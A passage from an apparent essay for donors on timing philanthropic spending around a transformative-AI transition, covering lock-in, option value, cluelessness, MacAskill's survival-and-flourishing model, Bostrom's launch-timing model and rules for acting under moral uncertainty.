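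The final division of space resources can wait, but until then they need protection from whoever gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and that sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. They suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to work out a fair division with better AI. It is doubtful that a country with an overwhelming lead would keep to it. The last major space agreement has lasted a long time, but this is weak evidence that such a country would comply, because for most of that time hardly anyone could have profited much from breaking the rules.

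Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is the best candidate to leave until later. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one. AI may later be able to do this theoretical work, and for most purposes an answer in 2040 will be as useful as one today. The exception is when a decision made before then assumes an answer. Companies may create vast numbers of digital minds before anyone knows how to count the interests of a mind that can copy itself. Under a rule of one vote per AI instance, most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. A donor could leave the theory until later and fund work on keeping such decisions provisional.

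### Lock-in and how it might happen

How much these early decisions matter depends on how long their effects last. In their 2022 work on AGI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The world can keep changing after that, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has narrowed.

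Since "notable" has no exact threshold, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he says an effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a substantial fraction of civilisation's future, and predictably changes how good that future is likely to be.

Following Finnveden and his colleagues, MacAskill describes how a dominant world power could preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, make all police and military robots obey that AGI, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As newer systems learn and change, officials would reload the original to check that the newer ones still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could do something similar for a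 treaty if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it.

In the past, even the most determined rulers died, and their successors wanted different things. Digital minds needn't die, and medicine might stop people from ageing. Rulers could also choose the values of the beings they create, so a dictator could design a population to love him and would have little need to spy on it. People might edit their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party. Rivals and new technologies usually upset rulers' plans, but one power might eventually have no rivals left, and there might be no major technologies left to invent. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners might keep them indefinitely even without a world government.

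A ruler wouldn't need all this at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that can secure its power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. How well this works depends on whether the government gets safer with each stage. If it has a 10% chance of losing power in every stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, or about 10 million years, but no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

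### The case against persistence

Nearly everything people have tried to make permanent has changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. But the comparison only shows that constant change can end, and gives no reason to think it will end soon.

MacAskill's historical examples are also mixed evidence. He mentions that Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, and that a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed Mass. This is good evidence that rulers try to entrench their values, but also that their successors undo their work. Mary failed because she died, and MacAskill expects technology to remove that obstacle. So his case depends heavily on inventions nobody has made yet, including a method for giving an AGI a precise goal that never drifts. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the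 most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument in *Weak point in "most important century"* and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

MacAskill guesses that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In statistics,

Variance now = expected variance after the events + variance of the updated estimates

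A fall of a third in variance therefore means that an informed observer who saw how the century turned out would typically revise their estimate of the future's value by a bit more than half of today's standard deviation (the square root of one third is 0.58), which is a large revision. But the donor can't see how the century will turn out. She has to know which way her grant pushes events, and she can't learn that from persistence alone.

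Some people who accept that most effects wash out make an exception for extinction, but MacAskill doubts that extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50%, human extinction would leave this part of the cosmos empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first seems, provided those other civilisations would be as good as ours. After an AI takeover there would probably still be a civilisation, run by AI, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future is already relying on some civilisations being better than others.

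### Leaving the choice to better-informed successors

A donor who is unsure which moral view is right has a further reason to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a credence of 0.6 in one view and 0.4 in another. Her money does 10 units of good if she spends it on the right view's project and none if she spends it on the other's, assuming that she can compare units across the views. Let u be the chance that her successors can and will use the money as the right view recommends.

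Spend now on the likelier view: 0.6 × 10 = 6

Leave it to successors: u × 10

Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later. She should wait if u is above 0.6. Waiting works only if the successors reflect well enough to find the right view, keep control of the money, and aren't bound by earlier decisions that rule out the right project. If these three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of at least about 84% for u to reach 0.6. If she were already 90% confident in one view, each would need about 97%, so option value matters most to people who are badly torn between views.

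She also has to believe that her successors' conclusions would be better than hers, not just different. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths to find may see a successor's change of mind as she would see value drift in herself.

### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord would apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. *What is existential security?* explains that his strategy has three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential catastrophe, then spends a long time working out what would be best, and only then tries to achieve it. He calls the second phase the long reflection and has suggested that it might take centuries or more, while MacAskill once said it might take perhaps a million years.

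Hanson (2021) objected in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that the many small choices of ordinary life add up within decades to practically irreversible changes. Stopping them for centuries would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group might be able to keep it going forever.

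In a forum discussion titled *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter replied that society could allow many hard-to-reverse changes during the reflection, provided it banned those that are irreversible even in principle and kept searching for the truth. That would need much less policing. But someone would have to decide which changes to ban, and Hanson answered that almost any change short of extinction is reversible if one is willing to devote enough resources to it. Others worried that AGI will probably arrive long before humanity is safe enough to start a centuries-long discussion, so the reflection may come too late to influence the decisions it was meant for.

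Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people can do moral philosophy cut off from the situations it's about. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a halt to physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. If they are right, stopping everything else to reflect may make the reflection worse.

MacAskill now uses a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a halfway stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A long reflection would be one version. He compares society to a teenager who has no career plan but knows that a good education will keep her options open. His provisional list of ingredients includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war,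 and debates that better arguments tend to win.

In footnotes to the forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of a worthless one would just qualify. He also thinks that reflection needn't take long if AI can do most of the thinking, so his proposal doesn't require centuries of near-standstill.

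David Mathers commented that if people are bad at describing utopia, they may be just as bad at describing viatopia. This seems too pessimistic about some of the ingredients, since one can know that nuclear war would be a bad start without knowing where society should end up. The objection is more worrying for the debates because, as Wei Dai pointed out, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. Another commenter asked when aiming for viatopia would mean doing anything different from fixing urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill's own example is whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, but he doesn't say in his essay which to do. Tristan Katz thought the answer was obvious, and that anyone describing a good outcome should also say that the priority is to delay superintelligence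 until it's safe.

### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

So far, the donor has known which outcomes to aim for. Cluelessness is the worry that she can't tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds in 2016. In the first, the possible good and bad effects cancel out. Someone who drives to the shops may delay a stranger, change which child he later conceives, and so alter history, but the driver has no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future saint. The second kind is harder to dismiss, because there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no obvious way to weigh them. A space treaty might prevent a race for resources, but it might also give one group of countries a legal claim that they enforce forever.

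Another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, considered what happens if the evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A rule called maximality permits an option unless another option is better on every probability in the range. Suppose the treaty's chance of helping minus its chance of doing equal harm is between −0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. If the stakes are V, the treaty's expected value is between −0.001V and 0.003V, so the donor may support it or do nothing. Raising V widens this range, but it still includes both negative and positive values.

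Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that the difficulty is more fundamental, because people are unaware of many possible consequences and can imagine others only vaguely. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly concede that even someone trying hard in 1925 to predict the next century would have come nowhere near foreseeing many of its major challenges.

The usual reply is that a few effects are robust, meaning that they are good, or bad, on almost any forecast. A permanent dictatorship would make it harder to correct mistakes, whatever the mistakes turn out to be. That seems right, though some ways of preventing one are riskier than others, since a world with several rival powers may fight more wars. The reply also justifies much less than longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, usually want to fund. It gives some support to work against seizures of power, but very little to writing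 a detailed constitution for the galaxy.

Money spent later has unforeseeable effects too, so cluelessness is a reason to hold money only if a donor's successors will understand those effects better, as the first premise of the deferral argument claims. Cluelessness doesn't clearly favour malaria nets either, because saving a child also changes the far future in countless ways. A donor could ignore all the effects she can't assess, but philosophers disagree about whether that's legitimate.

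### How much to spend on keeping options open

Together, these arguments support leaving many questions to successors while spending some money now on the conditions that would let them act on their answers. In the earlier notation, the purpose of this spending is to raise u. The arguments do not favour either early spending or holding in general.

Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks u is 0.5. If she spends $10 million on raising it, she has $90 million left to pass on, so u would have to reach about 0.56 for her own fund to do as much good. One donor of that size can't plausibly raise u that far, but other people's money depends on the same conditions. If u also applies to the roughly $370 billion in Ransohoff's estimate, raising it by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $37 million, while the $10 million would have been worth $5 million in expectation if she had held it. If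 only a tenth of the $370 billion would go to things she cares about, the gain falls to $3.7 million and she should hold the money instead.

A hundredth of a percentage point is an invented figure, and nobody has shown what $10 million of this work would achieve. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says that the case for improving the long-run future depends on how compelling the concrete actions are, and that he has so far described them only briefly. A large donor could fund the most promising actions now, along with research into whether they would raise or lower u, and still hold most of her money.

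## How worldviews rank the periods

Whether it's worth paying to keep successors' options open depends partly on what a donor hopes they will choose. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today gains little from options that will matter in a thousand years.

The table simplifies five worldviews and shows which period each one favours. Few donors hold any of them in a pure form.

| View | What it values most | When it usually favours spending | Belief that would change this |
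|---|---|---|---|
| Present-focused | Beings alive before the transition | Before | The transition will decide how long people now alive will live, and money can affect how it goes |
| Survival-focused | Avoiding extinction and AI takeover | Before, and early in the transition | Trustworthy AI workers will be able to do most of the safety research, which favours holding |
| Flourishing-focused | How good the future is if humanity survives | During, after some preparation | Surviving futures will be close to ideal anyway, or nobody can predictably improve them |
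| Suffering-focused | Preventing the worst suffering | Before and during, while people are still setting the rules | Nobody can tell which rules will prevent later suffering, which favours relieving it now |
| Duties and special ties | Promises, debts, family, compatriots | Before | The people she owes something to will need her most during the transition |

### People alive today have a stake in the transition

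A donor who cares only about existing people has reason to consider AI as well as malaria nets. Most people alive today will still be alive if the transition comes within twenty years, and it could kill them or greatly lengthen their lives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when such people should want superintelligence to arrive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

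(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

That threshold depends heavily on medicine being able to stop ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also gives every year of life equal value, however many years a person already has. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance.

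In those models, people can also choose when to launch. If they wait a year, the average person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile only if a year of safety work lowers that risk by at least about two percentage points (0.8 × 2.5), while at an 80% risk half a point is enough. For most starting risks, the best delay in Bostrom's models is at most a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so in many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

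In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads this as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that choosing the best date overall would require weighing other important factors, including the perspective that counts possible future generations.

A donor can pay for safety work, though she can't choose the launch date. If $10 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the earlier illustrative guess, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that money saves 80 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. Safety work would match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000 even if it were 40 times less effective than the guess. This doesn't count any life extension. A present-focused donor who still prefers the health charity must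 either doubt on empirical grounds that safety work helps or be unwilling to gamble on small chances of making a difference.

The case for bed nets is stronger for people who won't live to see the transition. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more reason than others to want an early launch of transformative AI, since they have less to lose. But they are also the people donors can most easily help now.

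### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Survival-focused and flourishing-focused donors both care about the long run. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a Forethought series, MacAskill (2025) uses a simple model to compare their priorities. S is the chance that humanity avoids extinction and other catastrophes that would leave the future with roughly no value. F is the value of the future if humanity avoids them, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

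Expected value of the future = S × F

Gain from completely solving survival = (1 − S) × F

Gain from completely solving flourishing = S × (1 − F)

In MacAskill's example, which is close to what he believes, the chance of survival (S) is 80%, and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best feasible future. Raising S to 100% would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If S were 99% and F were 1%, raising F to 100% would add almost 10,000 times as much value as raising S to 100%.

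No donor can solve either problem completely, so the ratio of 36 is a poor guide to the next grant. On the same figures, one percentage point of S adds 0.1% of the best future's value and one point of F adds 0.8%. A survival grant is therefore better if it raises S by more than eight times as many points as the same money could raise F. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is doubt about whether anyone can raise F, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He adds that the wider world neglects flourishing more than survival, because people already have selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

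He also thinks that a world that barely avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated and will have a worse future than most. If such worlds were half as good as the average surviving world, ensuring survival would gain 1% instead of 2%.

Solving flourishing would gain more than solving survival whenever S is higher than F. If S were 80% and F were 90%, solving survival would gain 18 percentage points of expected value and solving flourishing only 8. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether F is as low as MacAskill thinks.

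### Whether the best futures are a narrow target

The argument for a low F comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse. Their forum summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small and distant island. They measure value by comparing gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise, is as good as the second for certain.

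MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, at peace, on a restored Earth. Most people would presumably prefer this for certain to a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, which implies they consider it more than a tenth as good as the best possible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse share this intuition but think it's mistaken.

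One of their reasons is that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, so a society has to do well on all of them. A kind and prosperous society could still lose most of the achievable value by mistreating digital minds or creating the wrong number of people. If a society scored 80% on each of ten factors, it would reach only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the best outcome. They argue that today's world is rich enough to be wonderful, yet tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery.

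MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning that few futures come near the best one. If value grows in proportion to resources, as it does for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness, then a civilisation that uses a tenth of the reachable galaxies can't achieve more than a tenth of the possible value. Theories that put a ceiling on value can also be fussy. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that value still rises almost linearly with the resources humanity uses. If it applies only to what humanity adds, and the theory counts good and bad things separately, using one part in 10^22 of all resources for bad things could be enough to prevent a mostly great future. Theories that subtract the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling to humanity's contribution are less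 fussy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reject them on other grounds, for instance because a tiny shift in the balance could turn a worthless future into a near-perfect one.

Even if a mostly great future is a narrow target, people may hit it if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of powered flight. Hardly any way of shaping metal produces an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he was surprised how many people, including people who doubt that there are moral facts, expect most of humanity to converge on the best moral view. He and Moorhouse are less optimistic. *Convergence and Compromise* treats partial convergence, combined with trade between people who want different things, as the most likely route to a mostly great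 future.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that someone who is almost sure people will converge on the right moral views should work on survival, someone who is almost sure they won't should promote her own values, and someone in between should encourage reflection.

Carl Shulman objected in a comment that the argument for a fragile future undermines itself, because if a hundred things have to go right, a donor who fixes one still gets a terrible result. Raising the value of the future tenfold might only move it from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the best possible. Shulman would rather protect worlds that are on course to get nearly everything right from a disruption such as an eccentric permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the objection works for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that a donor can sometimes improve several factors together. Moorhouse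 added that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value even if no single factor improves on average. Suppose each of five factors is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. The expected product is 0.55^5, or about 0.05, if the factors are independent, and about 0.5 if they all take the same value.

A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the island is small, but asked why anyone should steer for it if they will probably miss. He would instead improve the ship, so that society keeps moving towards better regions wherever it ends up. This is close to MacAskill's proposal of viatopia, so the disagreement may be more about the metaphor than about what to fund. The more serious disagreement is about the measure. Moorhouse conceded in the thread that someone can coherently value a great life in her own part of the universe and an absence of horrors elsewhere, and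 may already expect to get both. For someone who does, F is high and survival is the better cause. Moorhouse also warned against calling a future hollow because it achieves only a hundred-thousandth of what's possible, since the people in it could still be far happier than anyone today.

### Suffering and obligations

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of the factors, no future can be worse than an empty one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because people might spread suffering wildlife through space or punish wrongdoers on a vast scale. MacAskill leaves such futures out of the series to keep it focused, but says preventing them could be the top priority under some values.

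Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving civilisation has a 95% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 5% chance of one worth −0.5 because of the suffering in it.

Ordinary weights: 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.07

Suffering counted ten times: 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 5 = −0.155

With the same forecast, a donor who uses the ordinary weights wants to raise the chance of survival, while a suffering-focused donor sees survival on these terms as a loss. Lowering the 5% would be an improvement by both donors' values, so it is the natural thing for them to fund together. The negative total doesn't make an AI takeover attractive to the suffering-focused donor, because a civilisation run by misaligned AI could also create suffering.

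Such work may have to happen early, so that rules are in place before anyone can break them. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, argues that distant star systems could create astronomical suffering while everyone else was too far away to intervene. It proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI able to enforce a narrow code wherever the probe goes. A donor who paid for this after the first unguarded probes had left would be too late. But the proposal could also lock in a bad code or repeat the same failure everywhere, so a suffering-focused donor who distrusts such plans might do better to spend her money on helping hens now.

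Views based on duties or special ties don't always rank the periods by how much good can be done in each. Someone who has promised to fund a clinic for five years owes the money now, even if it would do ten times as much good in 2032. A duty not to take part in harm could also stop her from buying AI shares, which would remove much of her reason to save money for later. MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. That seems right for a parent whose small child will be a teenager in 2035, since she owes the child protection from a disaster that year. It's less clear for obligations to people who are already old.

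### Which arrival date offers the most leverage

Moral views also affect which arrival date a donor should plan for. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Taylor and MacAskill compare three scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate the leverage of two kinds of work in each scenario, leaving aside how likely the scenario is.

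Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding one

Someone trying to prevent a takeover therefore has to ask how good the future would be without one. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated this by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on good outcomes in the rows above it.

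| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
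| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On these results, the future is worth about 30–50% more with medium timelines than with short ones, and about 55–90% more with medium timelines than with long ones. Taylor's printed figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. Using that value would lower the top of the second range to about 75% but wouldn't change the order.

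The short scenario does worse mainly because AI would advance so fast that a few people could seize power. In the long scenario, China is more likely to gain an overwhelming lead, and Taylor guesses that if this happened, the chance of extreme concentration of power would be around 50%. If she had guessed 25%, her estimate of the chance of avoiding such concentration would be about 85% in 2045 and 79% in 2027, instead of roughly equal.

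Forethought calls the note rough. Taylor and MacAskill describe some of the probabilities as "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked the short scenario highest if they had made the estimates on another day. They had expected longer timelines to look better until they thought about China. They consider the idea of counting the value of the rescued future more important than the numbers.

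Taylor and MacAskill think work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if full automation comes in 2–10 years. In their view, researchers who can start immediately should plan for the early part of that range, because talent will be scarce and they may be able to reduce the risk by much more than they could later. Funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, when there will have been time to build organisations and money may buy large amounts of AI labour. Work on the quality of the future has the most leverage if automation is at least 10 years away, mainly because avoiding takeover is then more likely. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether such work could also improve the future more by then, since they expect to understand the problem better but to have less influence over whoever is building AI.

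These estimates could give a survival-focused funder a reason to hold some money and a flourishing-focused donor a reason to start slow projects, but both would still have to multiply leverage by probability. By MacAskill's figures, an equal reduction in risk is worth 54% more in 2035 than in 2027, so preparing for 2027 would still be better if that date were twice as likely.

### Why moral and empirical beliefs cluster

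Taylor's and MacAskill's results for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because of the row on good enough values, where she puts 57% and he puts 16%. They may not disagree much about who will hold power, because MacAskill's estimate also reflects a moral judgement. He gives some weight to the idea that only people who start with broadly utilitarian sympathies would qualify. Any probability that the future will be "good" depends on a moral judgement, so two donors who expect the same society to exist in 2100 can report very different values of F if they disagree about how good it would be.

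Facts can also affect moral weights. MacAskill says that if humans, aliens and AIs would all converge on the same moral views after reflection, he would probably come to care about what happens on a cosmic scale. If they would not, he expects his considered preferences to be closer to common sense. How much the far future matters to him therefore depends on whether these views would converge, which he doesn't know.

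Beliefs also cluster for social reasons. Someone who cares about distant generations has a reason to read about AI risk, and the people who write about it often share her morals. She may adopt their forecasts because she trusts them on ethics. Moorhouse worries that his colleagues at Forethought share some views that are hard to pin down from outside, and that these views therefore influence their research without enough scrutiny. He also says that caring about the far future rarely determines which topics he chooses there, because most of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

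Suppose a donor learned both her concern for the far future and her belief in short timelines from one group. She thinks there's a 60% chance that the group has good judgement. If it does, each belief has a 90% chance of being right, and if it doesn't, each has a 30% chance. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that moral views can be right or wrong.) Each belief is then 66% likely, but multiplying as if they were independent gives the wrong odds for the combinations:

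| | If treated as independent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44% | 52% |
| Exactly one right | 45% | 28% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 20% |

If a donor treats her beliefs about when the transition will come and how much distant generations matter as independent, she will underestimate the chance that both are wrong, and so undervalue grants that would do well in that case. But it would also be a mistake to assume that the beliefs are either both right or both wrong, because the chance that exactly one is right is more than a quarter. She might be right that the transition is coming soon but wrong to rank distant generations so far above people alive today. She would then need advice for donors who expect an early transition but focus on the present, and she is unlikely to have heard much of it if she got both beliefs from the same group.

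## Rules that merge worldviews into one ranking

A donor who has closely examined where her beliefs came from will probably still find several worldviews credible, and these will still differ on when to spend. One way to decide is to merge them into a single ranking of her options and choose the top one. Other rules give each worldview its own money or votes. Philosophers have proposed several ways to merge worldviews, and how much money she would hold for later varies greatly between them.

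### An invented budget of 100 units

All the numbers in this example are invented. A donor has 100 units of money, spends x of them before the transition and holds the rest for use during it. Each worldview values the split at

Value = a√x + b√(100 − x)

where a measures how much good early spending does according to that view, and b does the same for held money, after allowing for growth and for the chance of losing it. The square roots give diminishing returns, so spending four times as much in a period does only twice as much good there. The best split again equalises marginal value:

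a / (2√x) = b / (2√(100 − x))

Squaring both sides gives a²(100 − x) = b²x, and therefore

x = 100a² / (a² + b²)

The donor finds three views credible.

| Worldview | Credence | a | b | Ideal x | Value at the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-focused | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 31.6 |
| Survival-focused | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 80 | 22.4 |
| Flourishing-focused | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 31.6 |

### Following the most credible view

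The simplest rule is to act on whichever view has the highest credence. Here that is the flourishing-focused view, so the donor spends 10 units early and holds 90, although she is 60% confident that early spending should get at least 80. This split achieves 60% of the best possible value by present-focused standards and 71% by survival-focused standards.

Many people do behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly. Gracely (1996) defended the rule in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*. He argued that ethical systems are such different ways of seeing the moral world that nobody can validly compare how strongly they support or oppose something, so one should act on the most defensible system. On his view, if the most plausible system modestly supports an action and a less plausible one strongly condemns it,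 we cannot say that the condemnation outweighs the support.

A small change can repair some of the rule's faults. For example, if the favourite view ranks two options equally, the rule permits either, even when one is seriously wrong on a less credible view and the other is acceptable on every view. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed in 2014 that the person break such ties with her second favourite view, then her third, and so on.

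Deciding what counts as one view is harder. Suppose the donor realises that her flourishing-focused view is two views, which disagree about the moral status of simple digital minds but both recommend x = 10. She gives each a credence of 0.2. The present-focused and survival-focused views now tie for the highest credence, at 0.3 each, so under the rule she should spend 80 or 90 units early instead of 10, though she has learned nothing about when money does the most good. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) points out that altruists usually sort worldviews into global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk, but could just as well sort them by moral theory, attitude to risk or standard of evidence.

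Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two theories count as one only if the person is certain she will never face a choice in which they recommend different things. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord objected that this splits most people's credence into tiny pieces. Their example is a woman who is 98% sure that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but doesn't know exactly how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of that view and 2% in utilitarianism, which gives no extra weight to the worse-off. Under the rule, she must follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions oppose it. Gustafsson later replied that if those versions obviously belong together, there must be some principled way of grouping theories, which the rule could use. That may be right, but a donor can't apply the rule until someone states the principle.

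She could instead choose the option most likely to be best, which avoids having to count views. In the example this still gives x = 10, because the other two views have slightly different ideals, so their credences aren't added together. x = 85 would achieve more than 99% of the best possible value on both of those views, but the rule gives no credit for being close to the best.

Gustafsson himself has since abandoned the rule he defended. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone who finds two theories equally likely and is about to read a new argument for one of them. Say the argument will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 according to the theory the argument supports and 1 according to the other, and a safe option worth 4 according to both. Following the most credible theory means taking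 the risky option whatever she reads. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so her plan is worth

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

on average, while always choosing safely is worth 4. The same sum applies if the second theory is true. She can see in advance that the rule will serve her worse whichever theory is correct, and she doesn't have to compare the two theories' units to see it. It is a little strange that her options depend on which way the argument goes, but Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer case without that feature. Since Gracely's reason for the rule was that such comparisons are invalid, an objection that makes none is particularly damaging.

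### Averaging across views

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should choose the option for which this average is highest, whenever the theories' units can be compared. If one unit means the same on all three of the donor's views, then

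Merged a = 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9

Merged b = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

x = 100 × 1.9² / (1.9² + 1.8²) ≈ 53

Every view then achieves at least 88% of its best value.

An argument for averaging is that it can recommend an option that no single view ranks first. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice that depends on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though the person choosing it is certain she is doing something slightly wrong. This case has the same structure as Jackson's case of the doctor with three drugs.

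They also argue that moral and empirical uncertainty should be treated the same way. Suppose Sophie is sure she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd. Donors often have similarly mixed doubts. Someone who gives b a low value may doubt that held money will achieve much or that what it achieves will matter, and may never have separated the two.

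Critics say that averaging demands too much. Peter Singer has argued that failing to give a large part of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. If giving is permissible on every view and required on Singer's, even a tiny credence in his view seems enough to require it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that there is also some chance that a person has better reason to spend the money on herself, so it matters how much is at stake on each view. Saving a child's life cost about $3,200 at the time. If someone ought to give up that much to spare a child a one in ten risk of drowning, at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, and a 10% credence in his view is enough to require giving. They are less sure about a one in a hundred risk, so a credence below 1% may not be enough. This is very rough, but it shows that averaging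 doesn't automatically favor the most demanding view.

### Whether the views share a unit

The figure of 53 relies on one unit of present-focused value being worth the same as one unit of flourishing-focused value. Neither view guarantees this, since multiplying all of a view's numbers by ten doesn't change its recommendations.

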